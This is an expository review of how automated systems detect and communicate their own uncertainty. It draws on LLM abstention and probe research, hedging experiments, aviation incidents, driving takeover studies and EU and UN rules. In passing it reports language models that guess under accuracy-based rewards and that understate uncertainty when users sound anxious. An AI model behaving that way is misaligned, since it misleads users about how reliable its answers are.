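A developer who selects models by accuracy would reject the check, while one who uses the penalised score would adopt it. This shows that the incentive exists, but not how much of today's guessing it explains. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) provides some support for a causal effect. It reports that a moderate training reward for "I don't know" substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

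Models do not always act on a stated penalty for wrong answers. The four models declined more often as the threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 points, each scored worse without the check than it would have by declining every question. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 frontier models with stated penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. At 100 points, answering is worthwhile only above 99 per cent confidence. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reviews several experiments with stated penalties and thresholds and reports that these changed models' decisions only partly or not at all.

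Moon also tested 12 versions of four small open models. At a threshold of 75 per cent, adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average share of declined questions from 20 to 91 per cent. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 per cent changed the share by less than one percentage point. The threshold had little effect even when the prompt stated the probability that the answer was right. Larger models may do better, as the SimpleQA results suggest, but a high rate of "I don't know" can result from the prompt's wording, so it does not prove that a model is taking into account how likely it is to be right.

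Moon's alternative was to apply the threshold outside the model, to a recalibrated estimate of how likely each answer was to be true. At a threshold of 50 per cent, this did better than the added line when the estimate was calibrated on the test questions themselves. At 75 per cent, it did worse than the added line when the estimate was calibrated on a different set of trivia questions, which is an example of distribution shift.

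Declining to answer when uncertain prevents only the errors for which a model's confidence is low. OpenAI concludes from its research that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline in this way. But a system that is 95 per cent confident in every case will answer the rare cases in the earlier example even at a threshold of 90 per cent, and will lose an average of 4.4 points on each. A penalty can make a model decline more often, but the model also needs a confidence estimate that distinguishes the rare cases from the rest.

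### Signals of error inside the model

The main evidence that learned systems register their errors comes from probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal activations. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that a probe predicted whether a model's program would pass its tests before the model began writing it. The probe's AUROC, the chance of ranking a success above a failure, was 88 per cent, against 66 for a prediction from the length of the prompt. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examined answers whose first 48 tokens did not yet state a result. A probe reached 76 per cent on these, while a prediction from surface features of the text reached 52, close to chance. Only 45 of the 412 answers were wrong, so the size of the probe's advantage is uncertain.

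The signal can weaken as a model improves. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (*LLMs Encode Their Failures*, 2026) trained probes to predict whether OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B would solve mathematics problems. When they raised its reasoning effort from low to high, its success rate rose from 87 to 92 per cent, but the probe's AUROC fell from 78 to 64. A more flexible probe reached 76. One explanation is that the probe reads the activations before the model starts to reason, when longer reasoning can still change the result. Some of the signal also comes from the question rather than the model. For one small coding model, the probe reached 91 per cent, but a classifier using only the words of the question reached 86.

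AUROC does not directly measure the share of errors an alert would catch. If the scores for right and wrong answers follow normal curves of equal width, an alert that flags 10 per cent of right answers would catch about 65 per cent of wrong ones at an AUROC of 88 per cent, 42 per cent at 78, and 22 per cent at 64. Even at 88 per cent, the alert would miss about a third of the errors.

A probe of a system's activations can improve on its existing confidence estimate only if the activations contain information that the output does not. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, tested this on 12 open models with up to 15 billion parameters. They used 50 labelled questions to find the average difference in activations between right and wrong answers, then used that difference to judge new answers. On three sets of knowledge questions, this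 did worse than the best method based on the model's own choice of answer in all 36 combinations of model and question set, by 3 to 26 points. The internal signal mostly followed the model's decision, so when the model chose a wrong answer, the signal tended to favour that answer too.

The one clear exception was TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. On it, the internal signal did better than the output in 11 of the 12 models, by up to 41 points. The advantage disappeared for Qwen2.5-14B, and the researchers suggest that the outputs of larger models come to match the signal. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) studied six code models that refine a whole text in stages instead of writing it in order. In all six, probes could detect whether the code was correct, but they had no consistent advantage over the models' own confidence.

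So learned systems do have internal signs of many of their errors. But the claim that a system's confidence shares the faults of its output holds up fairly well on these knowledge questions, and better ways of reading the same network may recover only a limited part of what its output misses.

### Monitors that fail for different reasons

A separate system can catch errors that the first one does not detect. The Volvo in Tempe had a factory-fitted collision system that could warn the driver and brake for pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for handling conflicting commands.

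Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact, 2.3 seconds earlier than Uber's did, and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. With no reaction from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that she walked in a straight line at a constant speed, so the real system might have done less well. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's system available while Uber's own system was driving.

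For text, the second system can be another language model. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, a separate model fine-tuned to read the visible answers predicted errors better than the probe on the first model's activations.

A monitor is only as useful as its performance on the cases that the main system gets wrong:

P(undetected error) = P(main system is wrong) × P(monitor misses it | main system is wrong)

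Suppose the main system is wrong once in 1,000 cases and its monitor misses 10 per cent of hazards overall. If the two fail independently, one error in 10,000 cases goes undetected. If both tend to fail on the same scenes and the monitor misses 60 per cent of the main system's errors, six errors in 10,000 cases go undetected. Engineers cannot see this difference in the monitor's overall accuracy. They have to test the monitor on the main system's actual errors, which are few if the system is good.

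### How different are rule-based systems?

Rule-based systems can also be wrong without any sign of it, as the XL Airways A320 was when two frozen vanes gave the same false angle. In Tempe, the error began with a classifier, but rules that engineers had written contributed by discarding the pedestrian's earlier positions and withholding the alert. A learned system with several kinds of sensor and a good monitor may detect more of its errors than a rule-based one with two identical vanes.

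The stronger difference is that engineers can describe the gaps in a rule-based alert more fully than those in a learned system. Anyone who knows the rule behind the 737's disagree alert can work out which vane errors it will miss. A manual can list these errors, so a pilot can know when the absence of an alert proves little. No such rule exists for a network with billions of fitted values. Its engineers can report how often it was wrong at night or in rain, if they tested those conditions, but they cannot list the untested conditions in which it will be both confident and wrong.

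## Telling people how confident a system is

A confidence estimate is useful only if it leads people to make better decisions. Displaying the estimate can't help when the system assigns high confidence to a wrong output. For other errors, whether it helps depends on how the system presents its uncertainty and whether the person can act on it.

### What a usable message contains

An alert should let a person work out what is wrong, what it affects and what to do. The Air France 447 crew could read which functions they had lost, but not why. The 737 MAX's AOA DISAGREE message named a fault, but the checklist gave no steps for it.

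The notice "confidence low" leaves out all three. If a partly automated car displayed it in fog, the driver would not know whether the problem lay in the sensors, the map or the steering. A usable version could read:

| Part of the message | Wording |
|---|---|
| What is wrong | Fog is limiting the car's sensors |
| What it affects | The car may not detect stopped vehicles ahead |
| What to do | Watch the road and be ready to brake |

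Engineers can write this message in advance if the car can measure visibility. A low score from a neural network usually comes without an explanation, but software can still display the evidence behind it. Suppose a language model answers a question about a medicine several times and gives a different dose each time. The software could display: "Repeated answers gave different doses. The other details stayed the same. Check the dose on the package leaflet."

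The instruction is the riskiest part of an alert, because people may follow it when the system is wrong, as the copilot of Air France 447 probably did when he followed the flight director. However, an instruction to look at the road or read a leaflet does little harm if the alert is false.

### Confidence displays for pilots and drivers

A manual can give a system's average reliability, but a display can also show how its confidence changes from moment to moment. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) compared these two kinds of information. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural network that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half of the pilots knew only the network's overall reliability, and the other half received continually updated information about its confidence.

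The pilots who saw updated confidence information had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the network's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response if it was not working, which matters because ice on the tail can require the opposite control movements from ice on the wing.

Two driving studies from 2013 also found safety benefits. In *Presenting system uncertainty in automotive UIs for supporting trust calibration in autonomous driving*, Helldin, Falkman and colleagues tested 59 drivers in a simulated car that drove itself through snow. One group saw seven bars showing how well the car could cope. These drivers took control faster when necessary, although they had spent more time looking away from the road. In *Improving the Driver-Automation Interaction*, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath used a simpler signal, a drawing of an uncertain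 face shown in unclear situations. When the automation failed, drivers who had seen the face had more time to avoid a collision.

Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019), in *Automation Transparency*, measured how much attention such a display takes. Their 34 participants sat in a simulated car that drove itself along a motorway at 70 miles per hour while they searched for targets on a tablet. One group also had an animated heart on the instrument panel, whose rate rose from 50 to 140 beats a minute as fog thickened. At the end, in the thickest fog, the car issued a takeover request seven seconds before it would have hit a stopped vehicle.

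Drivers with the display handled this better. At the closest point they were 2.8 seconds from a collision, compared with 1.6 seconds for the others, and they swerved less sharply, but they did not respond significantly sooner. They probably did better because they knew more about the surrounding traffic, since they had answered more questions about it correctly when the researchers paused the simulation earlier in the drive.

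However, these drivers spent about 12 per cent of the time before the takeover request looking at the heart. They reported more effort and disliked having to keep checking it. They also completed fewer searches on the tablet, even in clear conditions.

| Study | Display | Safety | Trust | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGuirl and Sarter | Updated confidence | Fewer stalls | Better estimate of accuracy | – |
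| Helldin and colleagues | Seven bars | Faster takeover | Lower | More time looking away from the road |
| Beller and colleagues | Uncertain face | More time before a collision | Higher | Better awareness of the situation |
| Kunze and colleagues | Beating heart | More time before a collision | Rose and fell with visibility | Less done on the tablet |

The studies agree on safety but conflict on trust, perhaps because average trust is a poor measure of success. A good display should raise trust when the automation is working well and lower it when conditions are bad, so the average depends on the test conditions. Helldin's drivers drove in snow, which may explain their lower trust. In the fog experiment, trust rose and fell with visibility only among drivers who had the display.

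The conflicting findings on attention are harder to explain. Helldin's drivers used the display as a reason to look elsewhere, while Kunze's gave up some of their other task to watch theirs. Kunze's heart display may have needed more watching than Helldin's bars. Kunze and colleagues suggest using displays that people can notice out of the corner of their eye.

The heart rate also matched the visibility exactly, and the automation failed when the heart was beating fastest. The experiment therefore shows what an accurate signal can do, but it did not test how drivers would cope if the automation failed while the heart was beating slowly, as would happen with a perception model that was confident but wrong.

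Pilots may also be unwilling to judge a system's reliability during an emergency. *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness* reports preliminary feedback on two prototypes for choosing a diversion airport. Pilots wanted a guarantee that the system was trustworthy and refused to work out how much to trust it at that moment. They seemed to prefer a version that pointed out relevant information earlier over one that ranked the airports when they had to decide.

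### What readers infer from a language model's answer

People who read a language model's answer usually see no confidence display, so they judge from the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much information readers lose this way. Across their experiments, 301 people each read one model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The model was GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' own confidence, calculated from token probabilities.

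The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 75 to 78 per cent. Readers of the models' normal explanations reached only 59 to 60 per cent, little better than guessing. They generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers then had the models begin their answers with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". To simulate a model that hedges accurately, they kept only the judgements for which the phrase happened to match the model's confidence. Readers' estimates became better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

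But this did not improve the readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions. Most readers lacked the knowledge to correct the model. When they replaced its answer with their own, they were right 33 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for the model on the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only if the person has a better source or can decide not to act.

The exact phrase can also greatly affect how much people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested many phrases in a simulated trivia task. People relied on 4 per cent of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 per cent of those with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96 per cent of those with "I am certain it's". They relied on 68 per cent of answers that began with a plain "I would answer it's", so they treated answers with no stated certainty as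 fairly reliable.

### Do hedges improve decisions?

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. All of them could search the web, and most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong on four of the eight questions. For two groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in a general form ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

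| Group | Participants' answers that were right |
|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 63.9% |
| General hedges | 67.9% |
| First-person hedges | 72.8% |
| No AI answers | 74.2% |

Only the first-person hedges worked significantly better than no hedges. This is surprising because the researchers assigned the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no information about whether an answer was wrong. The first-person hedges probably helped by making people more cautious about an AI that was wrong half the time.

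Such hedges could do harm with a more accurate system. Within the first-person group, a hedge raised accuracy from 43.6 to 52.0 per cent when the AI was wrong, but lowered it from 92.2 to 89.2 when the AI was right. If these effects stayed the same for an AI that is right with probability a, random hedges would help only when

8.4 × (1 − a) > 3.0 × a

which means when a is below about 74 per cent. This is a rough figure, because the separate results for right and wrong answers come from an exploratory analysis. Above that level, a hedge has to appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones to be worth including.

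Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how much this targeting matters. They used recordings of a puzzle task in which a person who cannot see the board describes a piece, and an AI model picks it out and places it. The 210 participants read the exchanges and decided whether to accept each move. With the model's original messages, they accepted 78 per cent of the wrong moves and could not tell right moves from wrong ones.

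The researchers then added a precise description of the chosen piece, and a hedge on moves they knew to be wrong. Participants accepted only 36 per cent of wrong moves and still accepted 74 per cent of right ones. In real use, however, wrong moves are not identified in advance. When the researchers placed the hedges according to the model's own uncertainty, which was only slightly better than chance at identifying errors, people deferred to the hedges but did not make better decisions, and in some cases the hedges did more harm than good.

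Random hedges helped in the medical experiment, but poorly targeted ones failed in the puzzle. One likely reason is that the medical participants could look up the answer, so extra caution led them to better information, while the puzzle participants had only the message.

### Scores, highlighted words and refusals

Numbers are more precise than phrases, and software can attach them to parts of an answer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three ways of showing an AI's uncertainty, using 192 people and eight medical questions, half of which the AI got wrong. One group saw a single score for the whole answer, another saw a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, a third saw uncertain words highlighted in red, and a fourth saw no uncertainty information.

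None of the three displays improved accuracy. Highlighted words made people agree with the AI more often, in 73 per cent of cases instead of 67. With the diagram, people opened the linked sources for 32 per cent of questions instead of 56, and searched the web less. The researchers suggest that people may have used the diagram to judge the answer's reliability instead of looking elsewhere.

The confidence scores may be part of the problem, since the researchers note that they often stay high when a model is wrong. The highlighting used token probabilities, which also reflect uncertainty about wording, so it can miss false words and mark true ones. The random hedges in the medical experiment, by contrast, appeared on half of the wrong answers.

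Other studies of numerical confidence have had mixed results. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which confidence scores improved performance at classifying text and answering questions. Poelitz and colleagues cite one by Zhang and colleagues in which people followed the scores but their decisions didn't improve, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI.

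A system can also refuse to answer. This prevents people from acting on a wrong answer, but they may not like it. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, had 599 people rate 18 responses from an AI that never refused, refused twice or refused four times. People were most satisfied with right answers, and more satisfied with wrong answers than with refusals, even though they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the right ones.

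When there were two refusals, giving a reason, such as conflicting information, raised satisfaction with them from 1.2 to 1.9 out of 5. With four refusals, the improvement was small and not significant. People did not rate a system's answers any higher when it sometimes refused. These ratings support the concern that training on user feedback rewards guessing.

Nahar and colleagues did not measure decisions, but the medical experiment gives some idea of when a refusal would help. On questions the AI got right, people scored 88.5 per cent with its unhedged answers and 77.9 without any. On questions it got wrong, they scored 33.0 with its answers and 64.7 without. If the same differences applied elsewhere, showing an answer would be better than withholding it when

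10.6 × a > 31.7 × (1 − a)

or when the answer has at least a 75 per cent chance of being right. The threshold would be lower for people who cannot search for the answer themselves, and higher if a wrong answer could cause serious harm.

| Form | Study | Decisions | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person hedges at random | Kim and colleagues | 73% right instead of 64% | Less desire to use the system |
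| Phrases matched to confidence | Steyvers and colleagues | No improvement | Better judgement of the model's accuracy |
| Description, with hedges on wrong moves only | Poelitz and colleagues | 36% of wrong moves accepted instead of 78% | Most right moves still accepted |
| One score | Villavicencio and colleagues | No significant change | Less confidence in own answers |
| Scored reasoning steps | Villavicencio and colleagues | No significant change | Less checking, less confidence in own answers |
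| Highlighted words | Villavicencio and colleagues | No significant change | More agreement with the AI |
| Refusal | Nahar and colleagues | – | Lowest satisfaction |

Expressing uncertainty in words has had the best results so far, but the comparison with numbers is not fair. The studies used different tasks and models, and the strongest result depended on researchers already knowing which moves were wrong. Trust and satisfaction are poor measures of how hedges affect decisions. In the medical experiment, the hedges that improved accuracy also made people less willing to use the system.

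### Does constant hedging stop working?

A common objection is that people will ignore hedges if they see too many. *The Scenic Route to Deception* (2026), which recommends hedging in navigation assistants, accepts that repeated warnings could tire users and make them trust reliable directions less. It calls how often to warn users an open problem.

For a disclaimer that appears on every answer, the objection is partly a matter of arithmetic:

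P(answer is wrong | disclaimer) = P(answer is wrong)

The disclaimer may remind a new user that the system makes mistakes, but unlike selective hedges, it cannot help anyone decide which answers to check. In the earlier example of a system with 100 errors in 1,000 cases, 40 per cent of the hedged answers are wrong if the system hedges on its 100 least confident answers, but only 18 per cent are wrong if it hedges on its 500 least confident. Hedging on more answers flags more errors but gives people less reason to act on each hedge, as with alarms and the cry-wolf effect.

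There is little direct evidence that people stop noticing hedges. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) suggests that people may stop noticing standard AI disclaimers through repetition, as they do with web advertisements. *Safety Nudges* (2026) cites research in which people paid less and less attention to repeated computer security warnings. In its own study, ChatGPT and Claude users installed a browser extension that warned them of risks in their conversations. All of them went through the period without visible warnings first, so other changes over time could explain any difference, and the paper calls for longer trials.

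The medical experiment is some evidence against the strongest form of the objection, because hedges on half of the answers still affected what people did. But the experiment covered only eight questions in about 20 minutes, and someone who uses a chatbot every day for a year may react differently. One participant found the AI too "non-committal" to trust, so frequent hedging may drive some users away before they learn to ignore the hedges.

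Many language models, by contrast, currently hedge too little. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews research showing that they do so because they favour decisive answers. It also cites a finding that models were less likely to explain probabilities when a situation was severe or the user sounded anxious, which is when a person may most need to know the risk. In the puzzle task, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification after 3.5 per cent of instructions and GPT-5 after 16.7 per cent, although many of the instructions were ambiguous.

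### What European rules require

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants, to supply instructions for use. The instructions must cover the system's expected accuracy and the known circumstances that could affect it, and must help the organisation using the system to interpret its output.

Article 14 requires the provider to enable the people who oversee the system to understand its limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, and override or stop it. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

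Neither article explicitly requires a confidence figure for each output. A provider could report average accuracy in a manual, which is the kind of information the less successful group of pilots had in the icing experiment. Article 14 better supports the case for a live display, because a person cannot easily notice abnormal behaviour from an average. Most general-purpose chatbots are not high-risk systems under the Act, so these duties would not cover many of the uses tested in the experiments on hedging.

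The duties do not yet apply. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law.

These articles largely exclude aircraft, because the Act leaves the details to aviation law. EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning is more specific about what a system should report during operation. EASA asks developers to monitor whether inputs stay within the range and distribution for which they have established the system's performance, and whether outputs reach a specified level of confidence. The system should alert the user to any departure and warn of unsafe conditions early enough for the user to act. In November 2025, EASA published its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI, intended to bring aviation into line with the Act's requirements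 for high-risk systems.

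## Handing over control in time

A warning comes early enough only if everything that has to follow it fits into the time before the hazard. When automation returns control to a person, the system has to detect that it is reaching a limit and announce this. The person then has to work out what is happening and act. The handover succeeds only if

t(detection) + t(announcement) + t(reorientation) + t(action) ≤ t(hazard)

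where t(hazard) runs from the moment the hazard could first be detected. Speed determines how much road this takes. At 130 km/h a car covers 36 metres in one second and 361 metres in ten. The table compares this with 60 km/h, the original limit in the United Nations rules for automated motorway driving.

| | 60 km/h | 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered in 1 second | 17 m | 36 m |
| Distance covered in 10 seconds | 167 m | 361 m |
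| Braking distance at 5 m/s² | 28 m | 130 m |
| Ten-second handover, then braking to a stop | 195 m | 491 m |

Suppose a car's sensors recognise a stopped lorry at 250 metres. At 60 km/h, the driver can take the full ten seconds to resume control and still stop. At 130 km/h, braking takes 130 of the 250 metres, which leaves 3.3 seconds for the whole handover. If the software spends some of that time confirming the hazard before it warns the driver, the driver has even less time to respond.

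### An autopilot that hid a shrinking margin

Some handovers fail even though there is plenty of time at the start. On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747SP was cruising at 41,000 feet from Taipei to Los Angeles when its outer right engine lost power. With more thrust on the left, the aircraft tended to turn and roll to the right. The autopilot countered this by turning the control wheel to the left, but it could not use the rudder and could turn the wheel only 22.9 degrees. The NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) uses flight recorder data to reconstruct what followed.

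| Time (Pacific) | Event | Control wheel | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:11:10 | The engine fails to speed up with the other three | Centred | Level |
| 10:12:30 | | 7° left | About 2° left |
| 10:12:42 | The engine stops producing thrust | 7° left | About 3° left |
| 10:13:10 | | About 20° left | About 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | The autopilot reaches its limit | 22.9° left | About 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | | At the limit | Level |
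| 10:14:33 | | At the limit | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | The captain disconnects the autopilot | About 20° left, then centred | 64° right |

The aircraft rolled onto its back and lost more than 10,000 feet in the next 33 seconds. The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet, after the aircraft came out of cloud and he could see the horizon. Two of the 274 people on board were seriously injured, and the dive tore off parts of the tail.

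For more than two and a half minutes after the engine trouble began, the main attitude display showed the aircraft level or banked very slightly to the left. Its heading had changed by only about four degrees. The turning control wheel was the only cockpit sign of the growing imbalance, and pilots do not normally include it in their instrument scan. The captain, who was watching the airspeed fall, disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster, apparently without realising how far the aircraft had banked.

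The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the instruments, and that over-reliance on the autopilot contributed. The procedure in his training manual was to correct the imbalance with the rudder and then disconnect the autopilot. Crews on two earlier flights had handled similar trouble with the same engine without losing control. But the NTSB also found that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control.

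The cognitive scientist Donald Norman argued in *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989; journal version 1990) that the fault lay in poor feedback and that critics were wrong to blame too much automation. The autopilot had masked the problem by making its corrections silently. Norman asked readers to imagine that the captain had handed the controls to the first officer instead. A human pilot who had to keep turning the wheel further would probably have remarked, "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more".

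Norman supported this with a fuel leak on another airliner, in which the autopilot quietly compensated as one wing became lighter. The captain saw that the control wheel was turned to one side only after the flight engineer mentioned an odd fuel reading, by which time the aircraft was about 2,000 pounds out of balance. In an informal simulator replay that Norman took part in, the flight engineer missed the wheel's position even though he had read the incident report. Information available in the cockpit can be too inconspicuous for the crew to use.

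Norman's third case involved no automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod after its captain apparently became incapacitated. The first officer did not realise this, because the captain seldom answered his calls anyway. Norman used the case to show that missing feedback is dangerous whether a person or an automatic system is flying. The case also weakens his thought experiment, because a human colleague does not always speak up.

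Norman wrote that once the autopilot reached its limit, the China Airlines crew did not have enough time to find the cause and act. But the flight recorder data suggest that a pilot watching the attitude display would have had time to respond. The captain took control 67 seconds after the autopilot reached its limit, and for the first 15 of those seconds the aircraft had not yet banked to the right. Better feedback would have helped this captain mainly by drawing his attention away from the airspeed.

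### Giving notice while some margin remains

An autopilot can measure its own effort. A simple alert would compare the control it is using with the most it can use:

share of authority used = wheel angle / maximum wheel angle

On the China Airlines flight, this was about 31 per cent at 10:12:30 and 87 per cent by 10:13:10. An alert set at 50 per cent would have sounded between those times, at least 33 seconds before the autopilot reached its limit and 100 seconds before the captain disconnected it. The captain could then have taken over while the aircraft was still almost level.

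Gradual notice also changes what the person has to do at the handover. A driver who has seen conditions getting worse may already be watching the road, as drivers were in the experiments with uncertainty displays. A pilot who knows the wheel is far to the left can hold it there when the autopilot disconnects.

A low threshold would cause more nuisance alerts, because an autopilot works harder during many ordinary corrections, especially in turbulence. The China Airlines aircraft was in light turbulence when the trouble began. Designers can require the effort to stay high and in one direction for, say, 20 seconds before the alert sounds, which filters out gusts but uses up 20 seconds of the time budget. They can also show the effort continuously on a gauge and sound an alert only in the last part of the range. The gauge produces no nuisance alarms, but it helps only a pilot who looks at it.

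Norman wrote that attempts at continuous feedback tended to irritate people, like a "back-seat driver" who second-guesses every action. He thought a competent programmer could easily write an alert for a particular case, such as excessive wheel movement, but that nobody knew how to make a system notice and report every kind of unusual trend. Gradual notice is also impossible when the margin disappears suddenly, as when a load falls off a lorry just ahead.

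### How long drivers take to respond

Researchers usually study takeovers by giving a driver another task while a simulated car drives itself, then issuing a takeover request. They measure the time until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 such studies with 4,556 participants. The studies' mean takeover times averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

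Much of that range reflects how much time drivers had to take over. The longest mean came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown. An earlier review cited by Zhang and colleagues found a mean of 1.14 seconds when drivers had three seconds and 3.04 seconds when they had seven. Drivers with more time use it to check the mirrors or adjust their seat, so the average is a poor measure of how fast they could respond.

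The next table gives the average change in takeover time when researchers varied one condition within the same study.

| Condition | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic present | +0.49 s |
| Visual task without a handheld device | +0.29 s |
| Able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s |
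| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal only | −1.41 s |

Several of these figures, including those for closed eyes and for sound or vibration, rest on five or fewer studies. The result for a second takeover makes the averages harder to apply to real roads, because most of the experiments tested each person more than once, whereas a driver who rarely has to take over may face a first request after months of uneventful driving. In a later essay on cars, Norman argues that automation is most dangerous when it does nearly everything, because people come to expect it to work.

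An average of 2.72 seconds does not make a three-second budget safe, because crashes depend on the slowest drivers. Conditions with longer average times also had a wider spread. Some studies left out people who never responded, which makes the averages too low, and only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Zhang and colleagues therefore decline to recommend a safe time budget. According to one review they cite, less than seven seconds is too little for a fully distracted driver, and according to another, ten seconds is adequate.

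### Hands on the wheel before understanding

Takeover time is measured up to the driver's first movement of the controls. A sound or vibration alone can make a driver grab the wheel before knowing what is on the road. To choose whether to brake or change lanes, the driver also has to find the hazard, check the next lane and judge the speed of the cars behind.

In some studies in the 2019 analysis, drivers who had little time or a demanding task responded quickly but dangerously, braking hard or steering sharply. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, a later analysis of 51 studies, also found that shorter takeover times went with harsher manoeuvres, less steady lane keeping and moderately more crashes. Engineers therefore cannot treat a short takeover time as proof of a good alert. The link does not show that responding quickly causes crashes, since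 emergencies force people to act fast and are also more likely to end in a collision.

The two analyses disagree on some points. Zhang and colleagues found that traffic lengthened takeover times and urgency shortened them, but the later analysis found the opposite for both. Heavy traffic could make drivers more alert but also give them more to check, so its effect may depend on the scenario.

The China Airlines captain is an extreme example of a pilot acting before he understood the situation. Ten seconds after he disconnected the autopilot, with the aircraft already rolling to the right, the recorder shows the control wheel turned 59 degrees to the right. The NTSB concluded that he had become spatially disoriented and that his actions had probably made the situation worse.

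### UN Regulation 157

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) includes a time budget for handing over control in its approval requirements for cars with automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake for long periods without driver input. The systems may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.

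The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand". The steps leading up to and following one are:

1. The driver activates the system, which then has to handle every situation, including its own failures. It continuously checks itself for faults and checks how far its sensors can reliably see.
2. The system issues a transition demand when it approaches an event it cannot deal with. A planned event is known in advance, such as the motorway exit on the car's route. An unplanned event is not, though engineers must expect it to happen at some time. Examples are roadworks, bad weather and missing lane markings.
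3. The car's own screens stop showing films or anything else unrelated to driving.
4. If the driver does not respond, the demand escalates. The driver has at least ten seconds from its start, and the system keeps driving during that time.
5. If the driver still has not taken over, the system carries out a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as slowing to a stop.

This sequence has two exceptions. After a severe failure of the system or the vehicle, the car can begin the minimal-risk manoeuvre without waiting for the driver. If a collision is imminent, the system performs an emergency manoeuvre. The regulation defines an imminent collision as one that braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot prevent.

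The ten seconds are useful only because the system keeps driving during them. If a load falls from a lorry 100 metres ahead, a car at 130 km/h reaches it in less than three seconds, so the car has to brake or steer by itself, whether or not it has called the driver. For a planned event, such as an exit, the system can set when the demand begins. A car at 130 km/h that waits ten seconds and then brakes gently, at 3 m/s², takes 22 seconds and 578 metres to stop, so it can begin the demand at least that far before the exit.

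When an event is unplanned, the car may have to slow down to give the driver time to take over. The regulation requires the system's maximum speed to depend on the weather and on what its sensors can detect, so a car in fog has to drive more slowly than on a clear day.

The regulation came into force in January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties. The first version allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, amendments adopted in June 2022 raised the limit to 130 km/h and added provisions on lane changes and minimal-risk manoeuvres. They took effect in January 2023. The regulation covers the approval of vehicles, while each country's traffic law determines what a driver may do while the system is driving, such as read or watch a film.

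### When Autopilot switched off

Engineers grade driving automation by level. Tesla classifies Autopilot as Level 2, which means the driver must watch the road the whole time and be ready to intervene without being asked. At Level 3, the driver may do something else until the car issues a takeover request. Level 4 systems need no driver within the area and conditions they are designed for.

The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), studied 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles at the scene of earlier incidents. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) reports that Autopilot gave up control, on average, less than one second before impact. A car at 130 km/h travels about 36 metres in one second and needs about 130 metres to stop.

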